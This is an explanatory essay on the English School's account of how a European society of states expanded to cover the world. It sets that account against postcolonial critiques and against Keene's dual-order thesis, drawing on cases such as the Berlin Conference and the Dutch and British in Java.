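# The English School account of an expanding international society and its postcolonial critics

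## What did the English School mean by an international society?

The English School is a tradition in the study of international relations. Its members, most of whom worked in Britain from the 1950s on, hold that states can form a society even though no government stands above them. Much of their historical work concerns how the society that European states formed came to cover the world. The best-known account is *The Expansion of International Society* (1984), edited by Hedley Bull and Adam Watson. Scholars of empire have since attacked that history, chiefly because the Europeans who practised restraint toward one another were conquering other peoples in the same centuries. Both sides use terms that Bull (1977) had already defined in *The Anarchical Society*, and much of their disagreement is about what makes a group of states a society and who belongs to it.

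### The people

The school grew out of the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a small discussion group of historians, philosophers and officials. Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, was its first chairman, followed by Martin Wight and then Watson. *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher 2008) reports that Wight, who taught at the London School of Economics, regularly wrote essays for the meetings but preferred to spend his energy on students rather than publishing, so most of his books came out after his death through the efforts of friends, notably Bull. Watson had joined the British Diplomatic Service in 1937 and turned to academic work after retiring early.

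Bull (1932–1985) was Australian, despite the school's name, which the critic Roy Jones coined in 1981 in an article calling for the school's closure. He studied philosophy in Sydney under John Anderson. His widow, Mary Bull, recalls in Bell and Thatcher's volume that he took from Anderson the view that any society is a collection of competing interests and that the main task of government is to find compromises among them. He saw world politics in much the same way, but without a government. Between academic posts he ran the arms control research unit at the British Foreign Office.

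Humphreys (2017) notes in *Bull's Political Vision* that Bull did not invent the idea of an international society. An essay published by E-International Relations argues that the five central chapters of his book are highly derivative of Wight and that his original contribution is in the first three. These chapters contain his definitions and discuss what order is, whether it exists among states and how states maintain it.

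### Anarchy and sovereignty

A state is sovereign when it governs its own territory without answering to any higher authority and other states accept that it does. If every state is sovereign, no government has authority over them all. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, but they do not use the word to imply disorder.

Many writers before Bull thought that states without a common ruler would live in disorder. They followed Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who had argued that people without a common ruler live in a state of war. Bull believed he still had to argue that world politics was a social realm at all. One of his replies was that states differ from Hobbes's individuals. In Hobbes's state of nature, the weakest man can kill the strongest in his sleep, but a large state is harder to destroy, so its government has less reason to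 strike first. Bull also pointed to anthropologists' studies of stateless peoples, who kept order through kinship, ritual and retaliation. He conceded that such peoples share more of a culture than the world's states do.

### System and society

Bull's central distinction is between an international system and an international society. States form a system when they are in regular contact and interact enough that each has to take the others into account. They form a society when they also see themselves as bound by common rules and take part in running common institutions. Both definitions appear in the first chapter of his book, and *Hedley Bull, states systems and international societies* (1987), a journal note written after his death, calls them his definitive formulation.

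A historian can show from records of wars and trade that two states belonged to one system, but showing that they belonged to one society requires evidence of what their rulers thought they owed each other.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is an example of contact without shared rules. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica (Aztec) empire, sent him envoys and gifts. Both men gathered intelligence, and Cortés made allies of Moctezuma's enemies. Each had to take the other into account, but they had no shared rules for how a guest should treat a host or a conqueror a king. Within days of entering the capital as a guest, Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner. Less than two years later, the Spaniards and their allies destroyed the city. Because two sides can exchange envoys without sharing rules, Bull did not count an exchange of messengers, or even an agreement, as proof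 of a society.

A minor document from the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, is an example of contact with shared rules. Ambassadors had quarrelled for centuries over who went first through a door or signed first, and in London in 1661 the retinues of the French and Spanish ambassadors had fought in the street over it. In March 1815 eight powers signed a regulation that sorted diplomats into classes and ranked those within a class by the date on which they had officially announced their arrival. France signed alongside the states that had just defeated it, the day before Napoleon re-entered Paris and the war began again. These governments were prepared to fight each other, but they took it for granted that they would go on receiving one another's ambassadors and that a common rule should govern how they did so.

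Bull saw world politics as having three coexisting elements: war and the struggle for power, international society, and loyalties and conflicts that cross borders, such as those of religion or class. These correspond, in that order, to three traditions of thought that Wight distinguished in his teaching: the realist (Hobbes), the rationalist (Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist) and the revolutionist (Immanuel Kant). Later members of the school turned them into a scheme of system, society and "world society", the last meaning a community of individual human beings rather than states. Murray (2015), in *System, Society and the World*, presents the three as always operating at once, so a historian who finds a society in some period should expect to find power politics there too.

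English School writers disagree about whether the distinction between system and society is useful. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, finds that Bull's treatment of it complicates everything he wrote about the balance of power, and reports an emerging consensus within the school that the distinction serves no useful purpose. Part of the problem is that Bull used the distinction in two ways. Sometimes it is a thought experiment, like Hobbes's state of nature, which helps to explain why states would want rules. At other times it describes the world, in which a European society sat inside a larger global system and gradually absorbed it. Little defends the distinction but thinks Bull's own evidence contradicts the second use. He argues that long before there was any global society, the European powers were deliberately balancing one another well beyond Europe, by different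 rules from those they followed at home. If he is right, the land outside the society was never simply without rules.

### Five institutions

By an institution Bull did not mean an organisation with a headquarters. He meant a settled set of habits and practices through which states pursue goals they have in common. He named five:

- The balance of power keeps any one state from becoming strong enough to dictate to the rest.
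- International law lays down the basic rules of coexistence and identifies whom they bind.
- Diplomacy lets governments communicate, negotiate, gather information about each other and reduce friction, and it also symbolises that they belong to one society.
- War, within limits, is the means by which states enforce their rights and stop a bid for domination when nothing else will.
- The great powers manage the whole, by preserving the general balance, containing crises, limiting wars and using their dominance over their own regions and spheres of influence.

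Bull's list of things that sustain order includes war and great-power dominance, which look out of place there. He included them because he was describing how states had in fact kept order, and he thought they had used force to do it.

Bull gave the balance of power a special place among his five institutions because he thought it created the conditions in which the other four could work. If one state is strong enough to break international law without fear, for example, the law binds the others only as long as that state finds it convenient. Little objects that the balance also depends on the other institutions, and that Bull's own chapters show this. Governments need diplomacy to learn how strong their rivals are, and sometimes they need war to weaken one. Bull also distinguished a fortuitous balance, which no one intends, from a contrived one, which governments maintain as a policy. Little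 takes him to mean that only a contrived balance can support a stable order.

The balance of power preserves the system of states by preventing any one empire from taking it over. It also protects the independence of the states within the system, though not equally and not always. Bull ranked the survival of the system above the independence of any single member, and both above peace. Poland is the standard example. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned it in 1772, 1793 and 1795, though Austria took no part in the second partition. Each took a share partly to keep the others from gaining alone. The three powers avoided a war with one another, but by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state. On Bull's account, the partitions were one of the things the great powers did in the name of the balance of power, not a breakdown of it. The number of states in Europe fell steadily between 1648 and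 1815.

*Power politics and small state survival* agrees that the European balance of power was never meant to keep the peace or protect every state, but finds that it accommodated small states in historically large numbers. Both can be true if a small state's safety was a by-product of rivalry among its large neighbours, regardless of what it did or deserved. The small state was safe as long as none of those neighbours would let another take it, and in danger once they could agree on how to divide it.

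### Pluralists and solidarists

Members of the school differ over how much states can agree on. Pluralists hold that states agree on little beyond minimal rules of coexistence, such as respect for sovereignty and some restraint on violence, and that a society built on these rules is worth keeping because governments disagree so much about everything else. Solidarists hold that states can agree on more, including the rights of individuals, and that international society should protect them even from their own governments.

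### The standard of civilization

Any society with rules of mutual restraint has to settle whom the rules protect. In the nineteenth century European lawyers did this with the standard of civilization, a test of whether a non-European state was fit for full legal recognition. Nobody codified the test, so an applicant could not prove that it had passed, and the existing members were the judges. Buzan (2014), in *The "Standard of Civilization" as an English School Concept*, finds that in practice the measure was whatever forms of government then prevailed in Europe. *The Standard of 'Civilization'* (Prott 1987), a review of Gerrit Gong's 1984 history of the standard, sets out the five requirements Gong reconstructed. A civilized state guaranteed basic rights, including property and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners. It had a working bureaucracy and some capacity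 to defend itself. It kept to international law, including the laws of war, and ran courts under published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike. It maintained permanent diplomatic channels. It also generally conformed to accepted practice, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows). Gong called the logic circular, since the norms were those of liberal Europe and a country that did not follow them was uncivilized for that reason. Europeans used the standard to decide which states to admit, and until a government satisfied them, they kept their own subjects out of its courts through "capitulations" and unequal treaties. They also used it to justify colonial rule, arguing that peoples who fell short needed a civilized power to govern them.

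### Dates

Six dates recur in the dispute over how this society grew.

- 1648: The Peace of Westphalia ends the Thirty Years' War. Writers conventionally date the European society of sovereign states from it, although the treaties dealt mostly with religion and the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire.
- 1815: At the Congress of Vienna the great powers redraw the map of Europe. They go on to consult one another about threats to the settlement, a practice that historians call the Concert of Europe.
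- 1856: The Treaty of Paris ends the Crimean War. The European powers declare the Ottoman Empire a participant in the public law and concert of Europe, but they keep the capitulations that exempt their subjects from Ottoman courts.
- 1884–85: Fourteen powers meet in Berlin and agree on rules for trade in the Congo basin and for new claims on the African coast. No African ruler takes part. Prott traces to this conference the idea of a "sacred trust" toward colonized peoples.
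- 1919: The victors of the First World War found the League of Nations and place former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under mandates, in which an "advanced" state governs a territory as a sacred trust of civilization. The statute of the League-era world court, drawn up in 1920, tells its judges to apply the general principles of law that "civilized nations" recognize, and the International Court of Justice still has the phrase in its own statute.
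- 1945–60: The United Nations Charter endorses the self-determination of peoples, and most of Asia and much of Africa gain independence. Buzan places the collapse of the term "standard of civilization" after 1945, when self-determination opened membership to nearly all peoples. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

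## How did Bull and Watson say European society became global?

Bull described a "standard European view" in which Europe invented a society of states and the rest of the world joined it. Little (2013), in *Reassessing the Expansion of the International Society*, points out that Bull did not present this story as his own, although scholars often use it to summarize *The Expansion of International Society*. Bull found "absurdities" in the view. China, Egypt and Persia were ancient states, yet it held that they became sovereign only when nineteenth-century Europeans let them in.

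Bull and Watson agreed that a European international society had gradually admitted the rest of the world, which is the expansion account that critics attack. But they added that Europeans made many of their rules, including the rules of admission, while they were expanding, and that for most of the period Europeans could not have imposed those rules on the large Asian empires.

The book came out of the British Committee, whose members had first wanted to compare international societies across history. In a longer version of his essay on the website E-IR, Little reports that they found the comparison too ambitious and settled on Europe's expansion. By the mid-1970s, when he spent four months teaching in India, Bull was already arguing that the passage from a European to a global order was a more fundamental change than the Cold War. He sent the committee a proposal in October 1978. In April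 1980, according to *China in the conception of international society* (2010), the members met in Oxford to discuss a paper by Gong on China, which became a chapter of the book.

Bull and Watson arranged 27 chapters by 23 authors into four parts: Europe and the outside world, the entry of non-European states, the challenge to Western dominance, and the new international society. Bull wrote three of the chapters, on Africa, the emergence of a universal society, and the revolt against the West. He used the phrase "revolt against the West" for the twentieth-century struggles of non-Western peoples against Western dominance.

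### Several regional systems

Bull and Watson held that no single system covered the world before Europe expanded. In their introduction, which Burles (2023) quotes in *Globalizing the international*, they describe several regional systems and admit that calling them "international" risks anachronism. Besides Latin Christendom, they name the Arab-Islamic world, the Indian subcontinent, the Mongols and Tartars of the steppes, and China.

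Each region had its own rules. In the Asian systems, one ruler claimed to stand above the rest, an arrangement that English School writers call a suzerain system. The kings of Korea, for example, governed their own country but sent tribute missions to the Chinese emperor and received their titles from him. In the English School account, Europe was different because several of its rulers tried for supremacy over Christendom and none of them got it.

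Little criticizes Watson for describing how Latin Christendom spread to the edges of Europe and then to the Americas without mentioning that the other systems were growing too. Christendom nearly doubled in size between 930 and 1350. The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, roughly doubled the territory of the Chinese empire in just over a century. Expansion was common, and it became clear only in the nineteenth century that Europeans could reach every part of the globe.

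For about three centuries before that, Europeans controlled more and more of the seas, but outside Mexico and Peru they could not push far inland. The military historian Michael Howard writes in the volume that local communities accepted them as equals and useful trading partners. On the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, Dutch, English and Danish companies paid African rulers rent for the land under their forts. At Canton, European merchants could trade only through Chinese firms that the Qing government licensed.

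Bull and Watson call the result a "loose Eurasian system or quasi-system", in which European states tried to deal with Asian ones as moral and legal equals. Little goes further and sees in it the beginnings of a global international society. If he is right, nineteenth-century Europeans expelled Asian states from a society and later let them back in. Bull and Watson report a similar view among Third World governments, which spoke of their "re-admission" to a general international society of states and peoples and held that the denial of their independence had been wrongful.

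Bull did not think a worldwide international society had existed between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, so he did not think anyone could have been expelled from one. Natural lawyers of the period, who derived law from human reason rather than from treaties and custom, had described such a society. In a passage that Burles quotes, Bull replies that there was no universal body of agreed law behind it.

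Lord Macartney's embassy to China in 1793 fits Bull's view better than Little's. Macartney thought he was opening relations between two sovereigns, while the Qing court recorded his presents as tribute. Trade at Canton went on as before, and the two governments could deal with each other for years without agreeing on what their relationship was. Little has a stronger case in the East Indies. The Portuguese found on arrival that they could not rely on a papal grant of land there and had to make treaties with the local rulers.

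### A society that took shape while it spread

Bull and Watson date the expansion from the late fifteenth century to 1945, so it began well before 1648, the conventional birth date of the European society of states. They therefore describe the expansion of Europe and the evolution of its international society as "simultaneous processes" that affected each other, rather than claiming that Europeans finished building their institutions and then exported them. Freedom of the seas is a good example. Grotius wrote the most famous defence of it for the Dutch East India Company during a quarrel over Asian trade, after a Dutch captain had seized a Portuguese ship near Singapore in 1603. European states later treated the principle as part of the common law of nations.

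The encyclopedia article *The Historical Expansion of International Society* also lists, among criticisms of the classical story, the point that European international society was already spreading as it emerged, so the encounter shaped it. Bull and Watson had made this point in their own introduction. The criticism is still partly fair, because Little finds that they never systematically explored its implications and that their book illustrates it only for the later stages of the expansion.

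In the E-IR version, Little is blunter about what is missing. Spain, Portugal, the Dutch Republic, France and England were empires while they were becoming states, yet the book contains no substantial attempt to treat Europe as a system of empires or to ask what the colonies contributed to European society. Little finds the omission odd, because both editors admired an early nineteenth-century history by Arnold Heeren that put the colonies at the centre. The book covers how Europeans restrained one another and conquered other peoples, but not whether the two were connected.

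### The nineteenth century

Bull placed the decisive change in the second half of the nineteenth century. Before then, he wrote, order in the world was only the sum of its regional orders. Afterwards there was a single global political system, dominated by Europeans. Several contributors explain how Europeans came to have so much more reach. The economic historian Patrick O'Brien points to falling freight rates, which made a worldwide economy possible for the first time. Steamships could carry troops and goods up the rivers of Africa and China, and where there were no usable rivers Europeans quickly built railways. They also had quick-firing, long-range guns, though Howard thought better medicine mattered even more in Africa and Asia.

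Little argues that none of this had to change the terms on which Europeans dealt with other governments, since they could have traded more on the existing terms. He thinks the crucial factor was a change in how Europeans and Americans saw themselves, which international lawyers helped to turn into doctrine. Ian Brownlie, who wrote the volume's chapter on law, says that by the middle of the century lawyers agreed that a state had legal personality only if other states collectively recognized it, and that recognition was "not dependent upon any objective legal criteria". They assumed that the states of Europe and the Americas had legal personality. Many governments elsewhere whose sovereignty Europeans had previously accepted no longer qualified, even if they themselves had not changed.

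Asante, a kingdom in present-day Ghana, is one example. Its ruler and the British signed a peace treaty in 1831. In 1874 British troops burned its capital. When the king sent an embassy to London in 1895 to negotiate, the Colonial Office refused to receive it. The next year the British arrested and exiled him, and in 1901 they annexed the kingdom. It is hard to tell from these events whether a belief in European superiority led to conquest or grew out of it. Brownlie says only that the legal change "interacted" with cultural chauvinism and racial theories.

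Bull wrote a separate chapter on Africa, "European States and African Political Communities", which he and Watson placed in the part on Europe and the outside world. The part on entry covers the Americas, the Ottoman Empire, China, Japan and the mandates, but has no chapter about the entry of an African state. The arrangement is apt because, apart from a few cases such as Ethiopia and Liberia, Europeans conquered African governments rather than assessing them for membership. Most of the African states that joined after 1945 were new ones whose borders European governments had drawn. "Admission" describes the experience of Japan or Siam (now Thailand) fairly well, but in most of Africa it describes only the last step of a process in which Europeans had first destroyed or subordinated the existing governments.

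### Entry on European terms

The states of the Americas joined first and, as heirs of Christendom, faced no test of civilization. Other states did face one, and Bull and Watson acknowledge that Europeans invented it during the expansion, when they were already dominant. Bull notes that European states themselves could not meet every part of this standard. It ruled out slavery, but Russia kept serfdom until 1861 and the United States kept slavery until 1865, and neither had to prove its fitness.

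Linklater (2010), in *The English School Conception of International Society*, notes that Europeans expected applicants to respect sovereignty, diplomacy and international law, and also to make parallel changes in how they organised their own societies. Most of those who designed the standard thought the process would take decades or, in many cases, centuries. European states by then generally treated each other's domestic institutions as internal matters.

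In the meantime the unequal treaties stayed in force. They placed foreigners under their own consuls' courts and set low tariffs that the host government could not raise. China's first was the Treaty of Nanking, which it signed in 1842 under threat of bombardment.

A state could remain a partial member of international society for a long time, attending its conferences without being the legal equal of the other states there. Twenty-six governments sent delegations to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, including China, Japan, Persia, Siam and the Ottoman Empire. None was African. Japan got rid of foreign consular courts that same year. The Ottomans' successor, Turkey, did so only in 1923, although the 1856 Treaty of Paris had declared the empire a participant in the public law of Europe. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in 1943.

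### After decolonization

The last stage turned a European-dominated society into a universal one. Mellish, in a London School of Economics thesis, argues that a society dominated by colonial empires became a global body of nation states between 1945 and 1970. The United Nations had 51 founding members and 159 members by the end of 1984. Bull thought struggles for equal sovereignty, racial equality, economic justice and cultural liberation had completed the process.

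According to Linklater, Bull and Watson concluded that a society including Western and non-Western powers on equal terms already existed to some degree. They were relieved that non-Western governments had accepted the equality of states, and they thought the West still had to answer these governments' demands for racial, economic and cultural justice. In other passages from their conclusion, which Prott quotes in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, they say that many of the world's states are states "only by courtesy". They also refuse to put most of the blame for the disarray of the 1980s on the new members, and point instead to the Russian Revolution, the two world wars, rapid technological change and nuclear weapons.

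Having an equal vote did not put every diplomat at ease either. The sociologist Ronald Dore observes in the volume that chairing a meeting, charming people at a cocktail party and knowing when to stall are parts of Western culture that middle-class Westerners pick up as children. Diplomats from new, poor countries had to learn these skills as adults.

### Why outsiders wanted in

Bull and Watson did not think that coercion alone explained how European society became global. They argued that too much stress on what Europeans did would leave out the choices of everyone else. Howard's example of Russian rulers, who imitated European states to compete with them, is the earliest. Ottoman, Japanese and Chinese governments did the same in the nineteenth century.

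Governments under pressure could imitate an enemy's army without accepting its rules, but they also found the rules useful. They had European and American textbooks of international law translated and cited them against the Europeans. In 1864, when Prussia and Denmark were at war, a Prussian warship seized Danish merchant ships off the Chinese port of Dagu. Qing officials used a new translation of a textbook by the American jurist Henry Wheaton to argue that the seizure had taken place in Chinese waters, and Prussia gave up the ships and paid compensation. Governments that wanted to end unequal treaties also had reason to learn the law, because the powers they had to persuade recognized no other.

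Bull and Watson also explained why the rules had to be reciprocal. No one stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a government has reason to keep a rule only as long as others keep it too. A ruler who claims to be everyone's superior cannot agree to rules on those terms. The Chinese emperor's claim could work within a region where the neighbours accepted it, but in a global society he would have met other rulers with similar claims. Linklater reports that, in Bull and Watson's view, states like China gave up their "hegemonial" idea of international relations because they came to see that order was more likely to last among equals.

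The argument that reciprocity brings about equality is sound for states that can retaliate but much weaker for the rest. Foreigners in China were exempt from Chinese courts, while a Chinese merchant in London was subject to English ones, and the British lost nothing by this as long as China was too weak to retaliate. Europeans also had a hegemonial conception of their own. Linklater notes that the equality of states had long been central to relations within European international society but not to Europe's relations with the rest of the world. If reciprocity were enough to bring about equality, it is hard to see why achieving it took a century, two world wars and a series of anti-colonial struggles.

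In their conclusion, Bull and Watson argue that Asian and African states kept sovereignty, international law and diplomacy after independence because they needed them to protect themselves from their former rulers and to manage relations with one another. The record in Africa supports the second reason in particular. In 1963 Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, pressed other African leaders to unite the continent under one government, but most of them preferred a loose organisation of sovereign states. A year later they resolved to respect the borders that existed at independence, over the objections of Somalia and Morocco. Spies, in *Africa and the Idea of International Society*, finds that African states have generally embraced sovereignty and non-intervention despite the aggressive way in which international society reached them.

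The same facts have a less flattering explanation. The leaders who took over in the 1960s held power inside the colonial borders and might have lost it in a larger union, and the United Nations admitted only states. Whether a government "chose" sovereignty in these conditions depends on how good its alternatives were.

### Where the contributors disagreed

Prott found disagreement as well as agreement in the volume. The editors admitted that they wrote from a mostly Western standpoint, but answered the charge of Eurocentrism by saying that the historical record was itself Eurocentric. Some contributors made points that support the critics. John Vincent wrote that Europeans had paid relatively little attention to colour in earlier ages of expansion and that in the nineteenth century Europe was responsible for "racializing the world". His argument and Brownlie's point that recognition had no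 objective criteria make it hard to describe the standard of civilization as a demanding but fair test.

Adda Bozeman and Dore disagreed about whether a universal society existed. Bozeman thought that the brief period of Western norms was over and that Western diplomats again had to work in a world without a common culture, as they had before the nineteenth century. If so, the states of the 1980s might have formed only a system. Dore distinguished universal values from those peculiar to each culture and saw a world culture emerging from the universal ones. Writing on E-IR, Little is not satisfied with either view. He says Bozeman assumes that the Western values of the nineteenth century were benign, although other chapters show that they included a standard he calls essentially racist. He also doubts that there is now any set of values that everyone accepts.

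Even the chapter titles suggest different views. Elie Kedourie, a historian of the Middle East, titled his chapter "A New International Disorder". Ali Mazrui, a Kenyan political scientist, called his "Africa Entrapped: Between the Protestant Ethic and the Legacy of Westphalia". The editors thought African governments had found the sovereign state useful, while Mazrui's title presents it as one side of a trap.

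### Claims that can be tested

Bull and Watson's account of expansion depends on the following claims, though they hedged several and did not state every one in these words. Later critics deny some or all of them.

- Before the nineteenth century no international society included both European and Asian states. Evidence that rulers on both sides appealed to the same rules when they accused each other of breaking an agreement would count against this.
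- There was one international society, and it grew. The claim fails if Europeans also ran a lasting order outside Europe on a different principle, with its own rules about who could govern whom.
- The main doctrines of international law came out of dealings among European states, and lawyers later applied them elsewhere. To refute this, a historian would have to show that lawyers worked out a central doctrine, such as sovereignty, in order to settle what Europeans could do to other peoples.
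- A non-European state could win equal standing by meeting the standard of civilization. A state that met it and still got worse treatment because of its people's race would be a counterexample.
- Governments that entered the society learned restraint and mutual recognition from the older members. If they learned that civilized powers may coerce their neighbours, and acted on the lesson, the claim is at best half true.
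- New states kept sovereignty because it served their interests. This predicts that they would defend it even when other arrangements were open to them and no great power was pressing them to.
- Decolonization replaced hierarchy with equality. The claim is false if the rules and institutions that states have used since 1960 still give some of them recognized authority or higher standing over others.

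## Did Europe run one order or two?

Bull and Watson left open how Europeans' restraint toward one another was connected to their conquests elsewhere. In *Beyond the Anarchical Society*, Edward Keene (2002) proposes the dual-order thesis, which holds that the modern world had two patterns of international order that developed over the same centuries. Among themselves, Europeans came to see toleration as the purpose of order, so each state recognized the others' independence and left their ways of life alone. Beyond Europe, the purpose was civilization. Europeans took over some of the powers of other governments and enforced individuals' property rights to improve, as they saw it, the peoples who lived there.

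In the book's conclusion, Keene says he aims to supplement the usual account of the European states-system, not replace it. He thinks the English School describes that system well and objects only to its treating Europe as the whole. Bull, for example, listed the East India Company among the anomalies of the states-system, whereas Keene sees it as a normal part of a different pattern.

### Who first described a system of equal sovereigns?

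Keene thinks the idea of a states-system dates from well after 1648. Conservative historians developed it in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries to justify containing the French Revolution and undermining Napoleon's empire. If Europe had long consisted of independent states that respected one another, then France was breaking with an established order when it annexed its neighbours. The idea of a society of nations is more than a century older, and the lawyers who developed it meant an order whose rules applied to all rulers and peoples. Keene notes that Bull reversed this sequence by starting with a system of states and then adding the rules that make it a society.

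An idea can be accurate even if people first used it as propaganda, and parts of this one predate the Revolution. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel described Europe as a political system of independent members who united to maintain order and liberty. The conservative historians did not all ignore the colonies either, as Heeren's history shows. Their politics may explain why the account stressed independence, but not why later scholars left out the empires.

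Keene's argument about 1648 is stronger. The German princes who gained from the Peace of Westphalia could make alliances, though not against the emperor, and they remained subject to imperial courts until 1806. Sovereignty in central Europe was therefore still divided a century and a half after it had supposedly become whole.

### What did Grotius contribute?

Bull read Grotius as an early theorist of a society of sovereign states. Keene thinks two of Grotius's main ideas fit the colonial empires much better.

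The first is divisible sovereignty. Grotius held that the powers of government, such as making war, judging crimes and levying taxes, could belong to different holders. He used this idea to defend the Dutch revolt, arguing that the provincial assemblies had always held part of the sovereignty and could resist when Philip II of Spain tried to take it. Blom and Somos (2020) also think divided sovereignty was important to his view of global order, and add that he could have found several bodies of law operating side by side in the Dutch trade of the sixteenth century.

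The second is a private right to appropriate land. Under certain conditions individuals could take land that nobody occupied, and if no authority protected their rights, they could fight a "private war" to defend them. When Grotius defended the seizure of the Portuguese ship near Singapore by a Dutch East India Company captain, he argued in part that a private party may use force where no court can hear its complaint.

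Keene calls the colonial practices that followed radical extensions of Grotius's position and doubts that Grotius would have endorsed them without qualification. Grotius wrote that the peoples of America lived in natural simplicity, and others later used this claim to help justify taking their land, but Grotius himself did not set out separate laws for Europeans and everyone else.

*The Long Goodbye* (2010), a study of how Grotius justified Dutch expansion, finds that he contributed to two political orders, one for Europe and one for the Indies, where company officials could be judges and executioners in their own cause. The historian Perry Anderson, in a *New Left Review* essay called *The Standard of Civilization*, objects most to Grotius's doctrine that kings may punish grave violations of natural law anywhere, even when they have suffered no injury themselves. He reads it as a licence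 to conquer anyone who stood in the way of European expansion. Even if Grotius's rules were universal, they could have had this effect, because in practice only rulers and companies with armed ships could enforce them on the other side of the world.

Armitage (2004), in *The Fifty Years' Rift*, admires Keene's reading of Grotius but objects that Keene does not show that anyone invoked Grotius's early ideas of divided sovereignty to justify indirect rule in the nineteenth century or the League's mandates in the twentieth. The long treatise in which Grotius defended the seizure of a Portuguese ship stayed unpublished until 1868, although his 1625 book, *On the Law of War and Peace*, was famous all along. The objection is a good one, but officials could divide a ruler's sovereignty without having read Grotius, so it weakens Keene's claim about where the colonial pattern came from more than his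 claim that it existed.

### Java and North America

Keene's main cases are the Dutch East Indies and North America. In 1749 the dying king of Mataram, the main kingdom on Java, signed it over to the Dutch East India Company. In 1755 the Company split the kingdom between two rulers, at Surakarta and Yogyakarta. They kept their courts, titles and much of their revenue, while the Company controlled their dealings with outsiders and had a say in choosing their chief ministers.

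In his doctoral thesis, *The colonising ethic and modern international society*, Keene (1998) finds both of Grotius's ideas in the westward expansion of the United States as well. The federal government took over the foreign relations of Native nations, which the Supreme Court called "domestic dependent nations" in 1831. It also acquired their land, by purchase, pressure or war, and turned it into private property for settlers. Once enough settlers had arrived, they could form a state that joined the union as an equal of the older states.

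Divided sovereignty may have meant little to the rulers concerned. Knapman's *Sovereignty and Treaties as Colonial Instruments* studies the British occupation of Java from 1811 to 1815 and argues that the British East India Company used the language of sovereignty to justify its conquest to its directors, Parliament and the Crown in London, not to engage with Javanese governments. British troops stormed the sultan's palace at Yogyakarta in 1812, and the treaty with him looks like a division of powers between two governments only from London's perspective.

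Armitage also thinks Keene generalized too far in concluding that colonial and imperial systems rested on divisible sovereignty. He finds that the idea hardly describes what Europeans did in Latin America, Australia or much of Africa, though undivided sovereignty does not describe it either. In Australia, the British government made no treaties with Aboriginal peoples and did not recognize them as having any sovereignty to share. Europeans claimed to be civilizing people in all these places, but they shared power with existing rulers in only some of them. Keene's argument is therefore stronger on the purpose of the colonial pattern than on its method.

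### Different rules or broken rules?

Keene argues that by the nineteenth century Europeans were not hypocritically ignoring the equality of states abroad, as critics often charge, but following a different rule there, which lawyers wrote into their textbooks. He writes that a British diplomat would have found it inconceivable to claim any of France's sovereign powers, but that a colleague in the colonial service would have thought it proper to take over an Indian prince's powers, even those guaranteed by earlier treaties, if progress required it.

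In 1875 the British put Malhar Rao, the ruler of the Indian state of Baroda, before a commission on a charge of trying to poison their representative at his court. The three British commissioners thought him guilty, but the three Indian ones did not. The viceroy deposed him anyway, for misgovernment, and put a boy from another branch of the family on the throne. Baroda remained a state with its own ruler.

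People who know they are breaking a rule usually hide it or plead an emergency, but the British defended their conduct in India with a doctrine. Henry Maine, the leading English legal historian of the time and then a member of the viceroy's council, wrote in an official minute of 1864 that sovereignty had always been regarded as divisible.

If Europeans simply broke their own rules, applying those rules to everyone would end the injustice. If Keene is right, applying them to everyone would leave the civilizing purpose in place, and people would have to decide separately whether to keep it.

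The line between the two patterns was less clear than the textbooks suggested. Austria put down a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, and France did the same in Spain in 1823. Both restored a king's authority rather than taking it for themselves, so these interventions at least differed from Baroda. Romania is a harder case for Keene. From 1856 an international commission ran the mouths of the Danube, on land that became Romanian in 1878. In 1883 the great powers met in London to extend the commission's authority and refused Romania a vote. They had also made their recognition of Romania conditional on equal rights for its religious minorities. Keene dates the civilizing principle's spread into Europe mainly from the First World War, but it had reached Europe's south-eastern edge at least a generation earlier.

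### The Berlin Conference

The Berlin Conference, held from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, produced a document that contains both patterns. Twelve European governments, the Ottoman Empire and the United States were represented. The Ottomans helped make rules for Africa while European consuls still judged European subjects on Ottoman soil. The sultan of Zanzibar, whose possessions included part of the East African coast, was not invited. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, cites a historian's finding that all the important European states acknowledged his full sovereignty at the time.

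The conference grew out of rivalry among Europeans. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French minister Jules Ferry wanted to check Britain's informal empire. Britain had agreed to recognize Portugal's claim to the mouth of the Congo, which would have closed the interior to other countries' traders. Meanwhile, an association run by King Leopold II of Belgium was acquiring territory along the river. Bismarck and Ferry settled on three subjects for the conference: free trade on the Congo, free navigation of the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities that would make new claims on the African coast valid.

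Most of the resulting treaty, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, is about what the powers owed one another. Ships of all nations could use both rivers on equal terms, and no power could grant a trading monopoly in the Congo basin. The Act provided for a river commission on which each government would have one delegate with one vote. Signatories in a serious dispute over the region had to try mediation before going to war, and a power at war elsewhere could have its Congo territories treated as neutral. Any power that took new land on the African coast had to notify the others so that they could make claims of their own. In the eastern part of the free-trade zone, free trade would apply to the territory of an independent sovereign state only if that state agreed.

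Africans appear in the Act mainly as people in the powers' care. Under Article 6, every power with sovereign rights or influence in the region undertook to preserve the "native tribes", improve their moral and material condition and help to suppress slavery. The powers also agreed to favour institutions that aimed at "bringing home to them the blessings of civilization", and they guaranteed Africans freedom of religion. They made these promises to one another, and no African government could enforce them because none was a party to the treaty.

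The two kinds of provision depended on each other. Giving notice of a new claim could prevent a quarrel between Britain and Germany only if both assumed that the land was open to Europeans. The rules on navigation came from the Congress of Vienna. On the Rhine, the states along the river ran the commission, but on the Congo the signatories would have run it whether or not they held any of the bank, though they never set it up.

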